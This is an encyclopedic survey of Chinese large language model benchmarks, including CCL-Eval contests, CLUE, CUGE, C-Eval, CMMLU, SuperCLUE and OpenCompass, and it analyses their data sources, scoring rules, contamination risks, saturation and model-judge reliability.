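# Chinese large language model benchmarks: CLUE, C-Eval, CMMLU, SuperCLUE, OpenCompass and FlagEval

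## Society contests, CLUE and the first Chinese leaderboards

Chinese large language model benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models that read and write Chinese. An open community of researchers released CLUE, a collection of nine tasks, in 2020. University groups later built C-Eval and CMMLU from exam questions, and SuperCLUE, OpenCompass and FlagEval publish rankings of current models. At its annual conference, the Chinese Information Processing Society of China (CIPSC), the learned society for Chinese language computing, holds a separate series of contests that is older than CLUE.

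### What a benchmark has to fix

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its makers must choose the questions, the prompt (the instructions that surround each question), the rule for marking answers, and the method for combining marks into one number. They also divide the data. Developers train a system on the training split, adjust it on the development split, and use the test split only for the final score, often without access to its answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores.

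An easy way to get Chinese questions is to translate an English test. *OpenEval* (2024), a test suite for Chinese models, still includes a reading-comprehension set made by machine-translating the English dataset SQuAD and correcting the result by hand. Such a set tests reading in Chinese, but it is a poor test of knowledge about China because its passages, people and institutions were chosen for an English dataset. English sources also have no fill-in-the-blank questions that only a four-character Chinese idiom can answer.

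*CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) used only original Chinese text. For natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it used a dataset with Chinese source sentences and Chinese student writers instead of XNLI, which is translated. The results give some reason to doubt that findings from English carry over to Chinese. XLNet-mid, which splits text with a tool common in English work, scored 66.51 on extracting answers from Chinese passages, lower than every other model tested except a deliberately tiny one. On a pronoun-resolution test, RoBERTa models reached 89% in English, where humans score 100%, but at best 81% on the Chinese counterpart, where humans score 98%. The pronoun comparison is loose because the two tests contain different questions.

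### How a society contest runs

CIPSC holds its contests at the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL), under the name CCL-Eval. They are shared tasks, in which teams have a limited time to build systems for one problem and are scored on the same test data. CCL has included evaluation workshops every year since 2017, according to the foreword to its *Proceedings of the Evaluation Workshop* (2025). CIPSC published the 2025 contest reports as *Proceedings of the 24th China National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL 2025)*, edited by Lin, Li and Tan (2025).

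Each task has its own organising committee, which defines the problem and supplies the data. Teams register and build their systems, and the committee then scores the submissions, releases the ranking and writes an overview report. Teams can also write papers about their systems, and at least two reviewers read each one. The 2025 round had 12 tasks, including ancient poetry, hospital diagnosis codes, hate speech and the quality of handwritten characters. It produced 12 overview reports and 46 system reports.

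Task 1 that year, the Fifth Spatial Cognition Evaluation (SpaCE2025), tested whether models understand where things are. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 1* (Qin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes 18,423 questions, with 13,363 in the test split. Three subtasks concerned language. In one, the model judges whether a sentence makes spatial sense ("lie face up in a prone position" does not). In another, it judges whether "on the train" and "in the train" describe the same scene. The other two subtasks posed seating and position puzzles, one in Chinese and one in English. The organisers fixed the instructions for every subtask, including the words a model could use to answer.

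The final score was the average of the mean accuracy on the three language subtasks and the mean accuracy on the two puzzle subtasks. The winning team, from China University of Petroleum, scored 0.7393 on the language subtasks and 0.8469 on the puzzle subtasks, for a final score of 0.7931. The baseline, the small open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without further training or worked examples, scored 0.4388. Of the 38 teams that entered, 12 submitted final results.

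The overall score averaged the language and puzzle results, but the top nine teams all scored between 0.71 and 0.74 on language, so the puzzles determined the order. The eighth-place team trailed the winner by little more than one point on language and by 21 points overall. For the puzzles, every team had to fine-tune (train further) the same 7-billion-parameter model that served as the baseline, so the ranking measured how well teams could make a given model perform. The runner-up's abstract, printed by Lin and colleagues, describes a method that includes extracting constraints from each puzzle, running through the possible arrangements and passing the problem to a solver, so ordinary software did part of the reasoning.

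The marking rule also affected the results. A puzzle could have one to four correct options, and an answer earned credit only if it matched the whole set. One team, HYQ, got 68% of single-answer English puzzles right and none of those with two or more correct options, though it got 71% of two-answer puzzles right in Chinese. This looks more like a fault in how its system wrote out answers than a failure of spatial reasoning. It also complicates a finding by Qin and colleagues, who paired Chinese and English puzzles that described the same scene. For the six best teams, the rank correlations in accuracy between the two languages were only 0.26 to 0.64, with HYQ the lowest. Even without HYQ, success on a puzzle in one language did not reliably predict success on its counterpart, which is another reason not to judge Chinese ability from English tests.

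### CLUE

Xu and colleagues signed their paper as the "CLUE team" and called the project entirely community-driven. They sent a call for tasks to Chinese language-processing researchers, kept seven of the datasets they gathered, and made two themselves (CLUEWSC2020 and CSL) because public Chinese data were scarce. The table below lists percentage scores from their paper, with the best of nine models for each task.

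| Task | What the model does | Test questions | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Sorts news headlines into 15 categories | 10,000 | 59.46 | 71.0 |
| IFLYTEK | Sorts app descriptions into 119 categories | 2,600 | 62.98 | 66.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 290 | 81.38 | 98.0 |
| AFQMC | Decides whether two customer-service sentences mean the same | 3,900 | 76.55 | 81.0 |
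| CSL | Decides whether all listed keywords belong to a paper | 3,000 | 83.63 | 84.0 |
| OCNLI | Decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3,000 | 78.20 | 90.3 |
| CMRC 2018 | Copies the answer to a question out of a Wikipedia passage | 4,900 | 76.58 | 92.4 |
| ChID | Picks the idiom that fills a blank, from ten candidates | 23,000 | 85.37 | 87.1 |
| C³ | Answers multiple-choice questions about a dialogue or text | 3,900 | 73.28 | 96.0 |

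CLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of the nine columns. Eight of them report accuracy, and CMRC 2018 reports exact match, the share of answers that reproduce a reference answer word for word. The top model, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, averaged 74.90, compared with 72.49 for the runner-up, ALBERT-xxlarge, and 85.09 for humans. The average gives 290 pronoun questions the same weight as 23,000 idiom questions, and RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large led ALBERT-xxlarge by almost 20 points on the pronoun questions. Without that task, its overall lead shrinks from 2.4 points to about 0.2.

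The human scores also call for some caution. For the five tasks that lacked a published human score, three trained annotators each labelled 100 test items, and the reported score is based on their majority vote. Individual scores varied widely, with the three annotators scoring 93, 80 and 67 on the keyword task. The team had also deliberately made TNEWS and IFLYTEK harder by training a very small model and discarding examples that were easy for it.

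All nine models were pretrained networks of the BERT generation: two versions of BERT, two of ALBERT, three of RoBERTa, plus ERNIE and XLNet. Such networks have learned general patterns from raw text but cannot follow instructions. To test each one on a task, the CLUE team added a small output layer (for IFLYTEK, one with 119 possible outputs) and fine-tuned the whole network on the task's training split. They did this three times for each task and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development split. The score of 74.90 therefore comes from nine copies of one model, each fine-tuned for a different task.

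This procedure suits chat models badly, because their users want one system that can follow ordinary-language instructions for any task. If evaluators fine-tuned a chat model on 53,300 labelled headlines, the score would be for a version nobody uses. But without fine-tuning, the model doesn't learn the dataset's labelling habits. A headline about a technology company's share price could be finance or technology, but only one is marked correct in TNEWS, and a model that has never seen the training data has to guess which. Evaluators therefore turned to zero-shot testing, with no solved examples in the prompt, or few-shot testing, with a handful. *OpenEval*, for example, turns CMNLI, an inference task from the CLUE team, into a question with options A, B and C and an instruction to give the correct answer without explanation.

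### Links between the society and the outside benchmarks

The best-documented link between CLUE and the society's conference is CMRC 2018, the reading-comprehension task. It began as a contest, the Second Evaluation Workshop on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension. In *A Span-Extraction Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) write that they hosted the workshop themselves, and they thank CCL 2018 and Changsha University of Science and Technology for providing the venue. They worked at Harbin Institute of Technology and at iFLYTEK, a speech and language technology company. On the Chinese version of the dataset's web page, they call the contest the second "iFLYTEK Cup". The workshop therefore met at the society's conference, but a university and a company ran it, and the organisers do not describe it as hosted by CIPSC.

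CLUE then included the data, and Yiming Cui, first author of the CMRC paper, is also an author of CLUE. On the download page, Cui, Liu and colleagues warn that CLUE's test set is only part of the original and that official scores require the full hidden set. The CMRC organisers calculated CLUE's human score for the task, 92.4, on their own test set. Comparing it with a model's CLUE score may therefore mean comparing results on different questions.

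CLUE also took data from company contests. AFQMC comes from a developer competition connected with Ant Financial, and IFLYTEK comes from a competition on iFLYTEK's platform. In their acknowledgements, Xu and colleagues thank several companies, including Alibaba Cloud and the joint laboratory of Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK, but do not mention CIPSC.

CUGE, which followed in 2021, was a more institutional project. *CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) lists contributors from Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University, Beijing Language and Culture University, the company JD and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose website hosted the leaderboard. They objected to benchmarks that collect available datasets and average the results. Instead, they derived seven language capabilities from the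 syllabus of China's college entrance examination and current research, then chose 18 tasks to represent the capabilities and 21 datasets to represent the tasks. Unlike CLUE, CUGE covered writing, conversation, translation and arithmetic as well as comprehension.

That breadth made a plain average harder to defend. Translation and summarisation are scored by overlap with a reference text, and even a good system may score far below 50, while a good classifier may score 90. Yao and colleagues therefore normalised each dataset's score against a standard baseline model before combining them, and reported results by dataset, task and capability alongside the total. The drawback is that the choice of baseline now affects how much each dataset counts.

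Some of CUGE's datasets came from contests, including one of the society's. For its humour-detection dataset, drawn from a television sitcom, CUGE cites a CCL 2020 task page. Other datasets came from contests at other conferences, such as NLPCC.

The two circles also share people. Maosong Sun of Tsinghua and Zhiyuan Liu, both corresponding authors on CUGE, are among the editors of the main CCL proceedings in *Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics (2025)* (2025). Sun and a third corresponding author, Xianpei Han, were among the editors in 2023. A fourth, Zhifang Sui of Peking University, co-wrote the SpaCE2025 overview. These editorial and organising roles at a conference do not establish that any of the four held office in CIPSC, and CUGE's author list gives only their university or institute affiliations. Shared authors and reused datasets do not amount to sponsorship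 either, and the benchmark's own address points to BAAI as its institutional backer.

### Contest or leaderboard

Contests and standing leaderboards measure different things, even when they share data. SpaCE2025 measured how well teams could get small models to perform on one narrow problem in one season. Its scores cannot be compared with those of earlier years because the organisers changed the tasks. In 2025, judging whether a sentence makes spatial sense was harder for models than recognising synonymous expressions, the reverse of what the organisers had thought in 2024. CLUE kept its questions fixed, so later models could be ranked in the same table as the first nine. Users upload predictions, the site returns a score for each task, and the team marks a result as "certified" if the model is open-source and they can reproduce the result.

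However, fixed questions become less useful over time, because each submission tells a developer a little more about the test and the questions can enter training data over the years, a problem known as contamination. A contest is less exposed to both problems. Qin and colleagues could put their whole dataset on GitHub because their ranking was closed, whereas a leaderboard that is still testing models has to keep its answers hidden. The CMRC organisers released the training and development splits but hid the test split and a harder "challenge" set, and they continued to accept models after the workshop through CodaLab, an online evaluation platform. The contest winner's score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 88 on the ordinary test to 37 on the challenge set, while the human estimate dropped only from 98 to 95.

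Contest teams can also submit more than once. In another 2025 task, which asked whether a sentence implies that an event really happened, 74 teams submitted 404 sets of results. In the frame-parsing task, where systems identify the type of situation a sentence describes and the roles within it, one team came first on test set A and second on test set B, so a small lead can disappear when the questions change.

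The two forms have also become harder to tell apart. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 7* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a literary-language contest, for which 89 teams signed up, as a general framework for evaluating large language models. The task on whether events really happened had separate tracks for systems with and without fine-tuning. In the reports that Lin and colleagues collect, the best accuracies were 93.96% with fine-tuning and 94.01% without. The comparison was uneven because the systems without fine-tuning relied on much larger general models, but the result still leaves little need for a training split. C-Eval and CMMLU had already omitted one in 2023.

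## Exam-question benchmarks: C-Eval and CMMLU

C-Eval and CMMLU test language models with multiple-choice questions like those in Chinese academic and professional exams. Both use the format of MMLU, an English benchmark of four-option questions in dozens of subjects. A model must answer from what it learned in training, with at most five solved examples in the prompt. C-Eval and CMMLU came out in May and June 2023 respectively, when CLUE was still the usual test of Chinese.

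### How the C-Eval team built the test

C-Eval came from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the University of Edinburgh and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. One of its three advisers was Maosong Sun, the CUGE author and editor of CCL proceedings. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes 13,948 questions in 52 subjects at four levels: middle school (7 subjects), high school (8), college (25) and professional (12). The college subjects include at least one from each of the education ministry's 13 degree categories. The professional subjects come from a national directory of qualifications and include exams for physicians, tax accountants and tour guides.

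The team avoided questions from the college entrance exam and other national tests because copies are widely available online and could easily end up in a model's training data. Most questions came instead from mock exams, which teachers and publishers write for practice. The Weipu website gave permission to use about 2,000 mock questions that it does not offer free to the public. Some other questions came from past college exams shared by students at leading universities.

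Most of this material was in PDF or Word files. The team extracted the text and separated it into questions, options and answers, automatically where possible and otherwise by hand. They rewrote complex formulas in LaTeX, a standard notation for mathematics. They discarded questions with fewer than four options and randomly deleted wrong options from questions with more than four. After removing duplicates, they checked the questions by hand several times.

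Huang and colleagues say they used mock exams and converted files as precautions against contamination. Both make it less likely that a question was already in a model's training data in usable form, but the protection is modest because most of the files were on the open web and any developer building a training set can convert them the same way.

Within each subject, the team set aside five questions for the development split, 260 in all. They randomly divided the rest in a ratio of one to nine, into 1,346 validation questions and 12,342 test questions. The development questions serve as solved examples in few-shot prompts. GPT-4 drafted an explanation for each and the team corrected it, so evaluators can also show models how to reason step by step. Developers use the validation questions to adjust their settings.

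As another precaution, C-Eval keeps the test answers private. Developers upload their model's predictions to the C-Eval website, which returns the score. This prevents the answers from entering training data by accident, but the questions are still public, and C-Eval (2023) offers them for download on its home page. A determined developer could pay people to answer the questions and train on their answers.

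The submission page is still online, though that does not prove the server still processes uploads. According to the page, users can upload answers to C-Eval five times a day and receive a score within seconds, with a breakdown by subject. A separate form lets developers add a result to the public leaderboard. The breakdown slightly weakens the secrecy of the test answers. In a subject with 200 test questions, correcting one answer raises the subject score by half a point, so a patient user could work out answers by changing one per subject at a time.

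The team also grouped eight subjects into a harder benchmark, C-Eval Hard: advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics, college chemistry, and high school mathematics, physics and chemistry. Together they contain 1,597 questions, about a ninth of C-Eval's total.

### From a question to a score

One published question from college economics asks what follows when the Lorenz curve, a graph of how unevenly a population shares its income, bulges further towards the horizontal axis. The four options combine a larger or smaller Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) with more or less equal incomes. The correct answer is A, a larger coefficient and less equal incomes.

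The prompt opens with a Chinese instruction to choose the correct answer to multiple-choice questions on the subject. In a five-shot test, five solved economics questions come next, followed by the Lorenz question, its options and the word "Answer:". The model continues the text, and a pattern-matching rule extracts a letter from its reply. The model gets one mark for A and none for anything else. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 67.6% on this subject, or about 336 correct answers out of roughly 497 test questions.

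C-Eval scores only the letter of the chosen option, even when the model writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues print a step-by-step reply to a computer architecture question that asks which value a certain memory location holds. The question gives the value, 3500H, which is option C. The model instead worked out a meaningless instruction address, added it to the location's address, and happened to get 3500H. C-Eval gives this reply the same credit as one with sound reasoning.

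C-Eval's headline score is an average over subjects. If a model answers $c_s$ of the $n_s$ questions in subject $s$ correctly, its score is $\frac{1}{52}\sum_s \frac{c_s}{n_s}$. An average over questions would be $\frac{\sum_s c_s}{\sum_s n_s}$, which gives large subjects more weight. Middle school geography, for example, has only about 108 test questions, and GPT-4 got 85 of them right (78.7%). Averaging its geography and economics percentages gives 73.2%, and counts each geography question as much as 4.6 economics questions. Pooling the questions gives 421 out of 605, or 69.6%.

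The effect is smaller over all 52 subjects. Weighting GPT-4's published subject scores by the number of questions gives about 65.9%, compared with the official 66.4%. GPT-4 led by 15 points in 2023, so half a point made no difference then, but it is as large as some of the gaps between leading models in 2026.

### What models scored in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows six of them, with accuracy in per cent.

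| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot, step by step | C-Eval Hard, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 37.6 |
| Bloomz-mt | 44.3 | 39.0 | no valid result | 30.8 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

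GLM-130B, from Tsinghua, was the best of the models built mainly for Chinese. It trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and engineering but by only 1.1 in the humanities. It beat ChatGPT in some subjects, scoring 59.9% to 46.2% on modern Chinese history and 67.6% to 56.6% on Mao Zedong Thought. Chinese training data apparently helped much more with facts about China than with calculation.

Step-by-step prompting didn't noticeably raise any model's average score, and it lowered GLM-130B's by more than 11 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the subjects require recall more than reasoning, and that some models had never learned to use such prompts. GPT-4 did improve in subjects that require reasoning, from 50.6% to 60.2% in college physics and from 53.6% to 62.0% in probability and statistics.

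This finding is now dated. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on questions from 36 datasets, including C-Eval and CMMLU. Letting open-weight models think before they answered raised their overall accuracy by six to nine points. Developers now train models specifically to reason, which they had barely begun to do in 2023.

### CMMLU

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from MBZUAI (an AI university in Abu Dhabi), Shanghai Jiao Tong, Microsoft Research Asia, the University of Melbourne and LibrAI, introduced a benchmark covering 67 subjects in *CMMLU*. They give the number of questions as 11,528 in the text, but their subject table adds up to 11,582. The *C-MMLU* documentation for EvalScope, a model-testing toolkit, also lists 11,582 questions in the test split.

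Four paid annotators collected CMMLU's questions from mock exams, quiz shows and other material, taking more than 80% of them from PDFs. The work took around 250 hours, or less than 80 seconds per question if that is the total for all four people. Li and colleagues then checked a random 5% of the questions and estimated that about 2% had a wrong answer key or no correct option.

CMMLU covers everyday life and Chinese culture more than C-Eval does. Its subjects include food culture, driving rules and traditional Chinese medicine. Its tables mark 15 subjects, with 2,572 questions in total, as specific to China. Science and engineering make up 17 of its 67 subjects, compared with 20 of C-Eval's 52. The two tests share few questions; a search for exact matches found 74.

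Unlike C-Eval, CMMLU has public answers for its full test, which Li and colleagues released with the questions. Anyone can score a model without a server and check someone else's result, but the answers can also end up in training data along with the questions. CMMLU's main defence against this was therefore the obscurity of its original sources, and it lost that defence when the dataset went online.

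For open models, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next word and took the highest as its answer. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did not expose these probabilities, so they had to write a reply, from which a program extracted the letter. This extraction can fail. When Li and colleagues asked Xverse-13B-Chat to reason step by step, its score fell from 53.0% to 39.3%, while the share of replies from which the program could extract no letter rose by almost 20 points. At least part of the drop in score was therefore due to failed extraction.

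GPT-4 had the highest five-shot score, 70.95%, followed by two Chinese models, Baichuan2-13B with 61.92% and its predecessor Baichuan-13B with 55.82%. ChatGPT scored 55.51%. GPT-4 led Baichuan2 by 17 points in science and engineering but by under 3 in the China-specific subjects. C-Eval had found a similar pattern with GLM-130B. Every model did worse on questions that list several statements and ask which are true, a common type in Chinese exams. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 51% on these questions and 70% on the rest.

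### Saturation and differences of one point

By 2026, developers were reporting scores above 90% on both tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model family, gives scores for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. These models were given five solved examples in the prompt. Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen3.5 compared finished models from several companies on C-Eval but did not include CMMLU among the knowledge tests.

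| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 90.4 | 88.9 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 92.1 | 90.4 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 93.1 | 90.8 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | – | Alibaba Cloud |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | – | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 93.0 | – | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4 | – | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.7 | – | Alibaba Cloud |
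| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 | – | Alibaba Cloud |

These scores show saturation, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base beat V3.2-Base by 2.7 points on C-Eval and 1.9 on CMMLU, but by 26.9 on Simple-QA Verified, a test of short factual answers. The contrast is smaller when measured by mistakes, since the newer model made 28% fewer on C-Eval and 38% fewer on Simple-QA Verified. C-Eval can still measure progress, but its scores have little room left to rise.

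A one-point gap on C-Eval's test split is about 123 questions. For a model that scores 93%, the margin of error from the choice of questions is roughly half a point either way on the full test split and about 1.4 points on the validation split, whose answers are public. Scores and rankings can also differ between the splits. In the 2023 zero-shot results, ChatGPT narrowly beat Claude-v1.3 on the test split but lost to it on the validation split, and LLaMA-65B scored almost four points higher on validation than on test.

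The test set-up can affect scores more than sampling luck does. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options five times, ChatGPT's C-Eval average varied with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) describes a Chinese adaptation of the open model Mixtral that scored 42.5% on CMMLU with no examples and 51.0% with examples. DeepSeek ran all three of its models with the same settings and treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. Comparing those models with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing DeepSeek's 93.1 with Alibaba's 93.0, which came from a different kind of model in a different test.

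Wrong answer keys are a further limitation. Li and colleagues argued that 2% noise in CMMLU did not compromise their results because most models struggled to reach 60%. This was reasonable in 2023, but it doesn't hold for a model scoring 90.8%, because 2% of CMMLU is about 230 questions, twice as many as a one-point lead. On a question with a wrong key, a model loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one if it has memorised the key. The 2% estimate is also rough, since it comes from a 5% sample that is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Huang and colleagues give no error rate for C-Eval, so it is unclear how many of the last 6 or 7 points a perfect model could gain.

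Score trackers add to the confusion. LLM Stats' *C-Eval* page ranks Qwen3.6 Plus first with 93.3%, although Alibaba's table lists three models with higher scores. The page uses developer-supplied figures for 17 models, so its ranking depends partly on which figures it has collected.

Scores on these tests still vary widely among smaller models and those made outside China. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page lists C-Eval scores of 76.2 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 82.2 for GPT-5-mini and 92.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the English MMLU, the three score between 91.0 and 93.8. The wider gap on C-Eval could reflect Qwen3-235B's better knowledge of China, more training on Chinese exam questions, or both.

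Duan and colleagues also found that scores varied widely among decision models, which pick from a list of options in one step instead of writing a reply. On 200 questions from each test, the strongest model, Jev, scored 84.5% on C-Eval and 89.0% on CMMLU, while the weakest did no better than guessing. Because the sample was small, Jev's C-Eval score has a margin of error of about five points.

Some evaluators no longer use C-Eval or CMMLU to rank the best models. The academic leaderboard in *OpenCompass* (2026) averages six other tests, which cover instruction-following, expert knowledge, mathematics and programming.

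## How SuperCLUE, OpenCompass and FlagEval rank models

C-Eval and CMMLU no longer separate the best models, and multiple-choice exams don't test writing, conversation or programming well. Three organisations publish broader rankings: the CLUE team runs SuperCLUE, Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) runs FlagEval. All three have to mark answers that have no single correct form. One solution is a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Another is an arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote.

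### SuperCLUE's 2023 design

The CLUE team built SuperCLUE with researchers from Westlake University. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) began with an arena called the LangYa Leaderboard, which collected 9,900 user votes. The team sorted users' requests into ten categories, including small talk, code, calculation and safety. For each category they chose 30 questions and wrote a follow-up to each, making 600 open questions. The team then used GPT-3.5 to turn the 300 opening questions into multiple-choice items, which human reviewers corrected. This let them compare open and multiple-choice testing on the same material.

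GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers. For each question, it compared the tested model's answer with ChatGPT's and either chose the better one or declared a tie. A model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won or tied. The table shows the seven models that also had user votes, which the team scored in the same way.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open, first question | Open, follow-up | User votes |
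|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant-v1 | 64.33 | 69.62 | 69.36 | 86.00 |
| MiniMax | 60.67 | 65.32 | 47.34 | 86.69 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.67 | 42.33 | 30.67 | 85.63 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.24 | 51.19 | 30.14 | 82.76 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.67 | 29.05 | 14.12 | 72.48 |
| MOSS | 41.00 | 27.00 | 15.20 | 69.01 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.67 | 17.17 | 6.64 | 80.15 |

The full comparison covered 11 models, eight of them Chinese. Seven of those eight scored between 55% and 61% on multiple choice, while all eight ranged from 27% to 65% on the first open questions. The two scores did not correlate significantly (Pearson 0.55, p = 0.15), and Xu and colleagues concluded that multiple choice cannot fully reflect how models perform in open conversation.

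The spread supports them better than the correlation. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. Adding the other three models from the same results (GPT-4, Claude-instant and RWKV) raises the correlation to about 0.77, which is significant. Multiple-choice scores could be used to distinguish a strong model from a very weak one, but not to rank the models in the middle.

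Xu and colleagues also looked for the mix of scores that best predicted user votes. They chose 0.49 times the multiple-choice score plus 0.51 times the follow-up score, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the votes, compared with 0.90 for the follow-up score alone. Recalculating from the published scores reproduces the 0.94 with just five models: MiniMax, the two ChatGLMs, Ziya and MOSS. The team measured the fit on the same five models it had used to choose the weights. Adding Claude-instant and RWKV lowers the correlation to 0.61, which is no longer significant. Most of the drop is due to RWKV, which came last on every test but won or tied 80% of its user comparisons.

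The user votes did not separate the models well. A tie counts as a success for both sides, and the seven models had an average success rate of about 80%. If they mostly faced each other, users must have declared a tie around 60% of the time. MiniMax led ChatGLM2-6B by only one point in user votes, though their GPT-4 scores on follow-up questions were 17 points apart.

To check GPT-4's judgments, people compared a sample of the same answers. Xu and colleagues report "a high agreement of 80%", but this is a correlation of 0.80 between the models' average win rates as judged by GPT-4 and by people. It does not directly measure how often GPT-4 and a person chose the same answer. GPT-4 also judged its own replies, and gave itself 94.6%. One of the paper's examples is a riddle about how to throw a ball so that it comes back without touching anything. The usual answer is to throw it straight up.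 GPT-4 preferred a reply with tips on spin and choosing the right ball to one that came closer by mentioning gravity.

### SuperCLUE from 2024 to 2026

By April 2024 the SuperCLUE test had 2,194 questions and covered 32 models. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and three other models graded each answer from 1 to 5. Using four judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but GPT-4 Turbo was both a judge and the top-ranked model, scoring more than four points above the best Chinese models. The SuperCLUE team reviewed the judges' grades on 100 random questions and put their average reliability at 93.8%. The team also found very high correlations with Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, now called LM Arena.

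In 2026 the general ranking concentrated on harder tasks. The July list covered 12 Chinese models. Agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps, made up 25% of the total. *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, gives the other weights as 18% for mathematics, 9% for planning tasks as an agent, and 16% each for science, following precise instructions and avoiding made-up facts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 70.68.

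The November edition dropped science and planning and added very long texts, leaving five tasks. TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) gives the results for 19 models on 5 November, when Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored highest among Chinese models. Two weeks later SuperCLUE added Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Tencent's Hy4, as 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports. SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, so all three now share first place among Chinese models. The table combines the leading scores from the two reports.

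| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | Google | 73.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | OpenAI | 71.76 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 61.61 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 61.46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 61.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 58.95 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 50.66 |

Scores from different editions are not comparable. Qwen3.8-Max led in July with 71.48, but the version dated 2 September scored about 43 in November. The drop is more likely due to the change of tasks than to a loss of ability.

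The one-point tie rule also looks too narrow. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on agentic coding, which is 15 out of 26, and the other coding percentages that 快科技 reports also fit a set of 26 problems. If the set is that small, a score of 15 has a sampling margin of about 19 percentage points either way, or nearly four points on the total if the five tasks count equally. Comparisons between models are somewhat steadier because they all face the same problems, but solving one more coding problem would still add almost 0.8 points to a model's total.

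Speed affected the coding results too. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 ran out of time on 69% of the problems, while Qwen4-Max finished them all and scored the equivalent of four problems higher. Some of that gain may have come from finishing on time rather than from better programming. The older model still scored 42%, so a timeout evidently did not always mean a zero.

### OpenCompass, from configuration to score

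OpenCompass is primarily free software for testing models. It supports more than 100 datasets and works with models run on a laboratory's own machines or accessed over the internet. The technical report *OpenCompass* divides an evaluation into stages. Suppose a researcher wants to compare three chat models on C-Eval and a set of mathematics problems.

The researcher starts with a configuration file that specifies the models, datasets, prompts and scoring method. The software pairs every model with every dataset, which gives six combinations here, and its Partitioner splits them into small independent jobs. The Runner sends the jobs to available computers and retries any that fail. Each inference job builds the prompts, with solved examples if the configuration specifies them, and saves the model's replies. Separate scoring jobs then load the replies and reference answers, remove irrelevant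 text and calculate the scores. The Summarizer combines the results, for example by averaging C-Eval's 52 subjects into one score.

Because the software stores replies separately from scores, a researcher can change the scoring rule without running the models again. But two laboratories' results are not comparable if their configuration files differ. Base models also usually need a different procedure that compares answer probabilities, as CMMLU's does.

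OpenCompass marks replies in three ways. A rule-based evaluator checks the reply for a letter or a pattern, or checks whether two formulas are equivalent. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. For example, a simple text match fails if the reference answer is "12 km" and the model writes "twelve kilometres". A model judge can recognise that the two are the same, but it requires an extra model call and may make errors. For creative or open-ended tasks, the judge compares the reply with one from a leading closed model.

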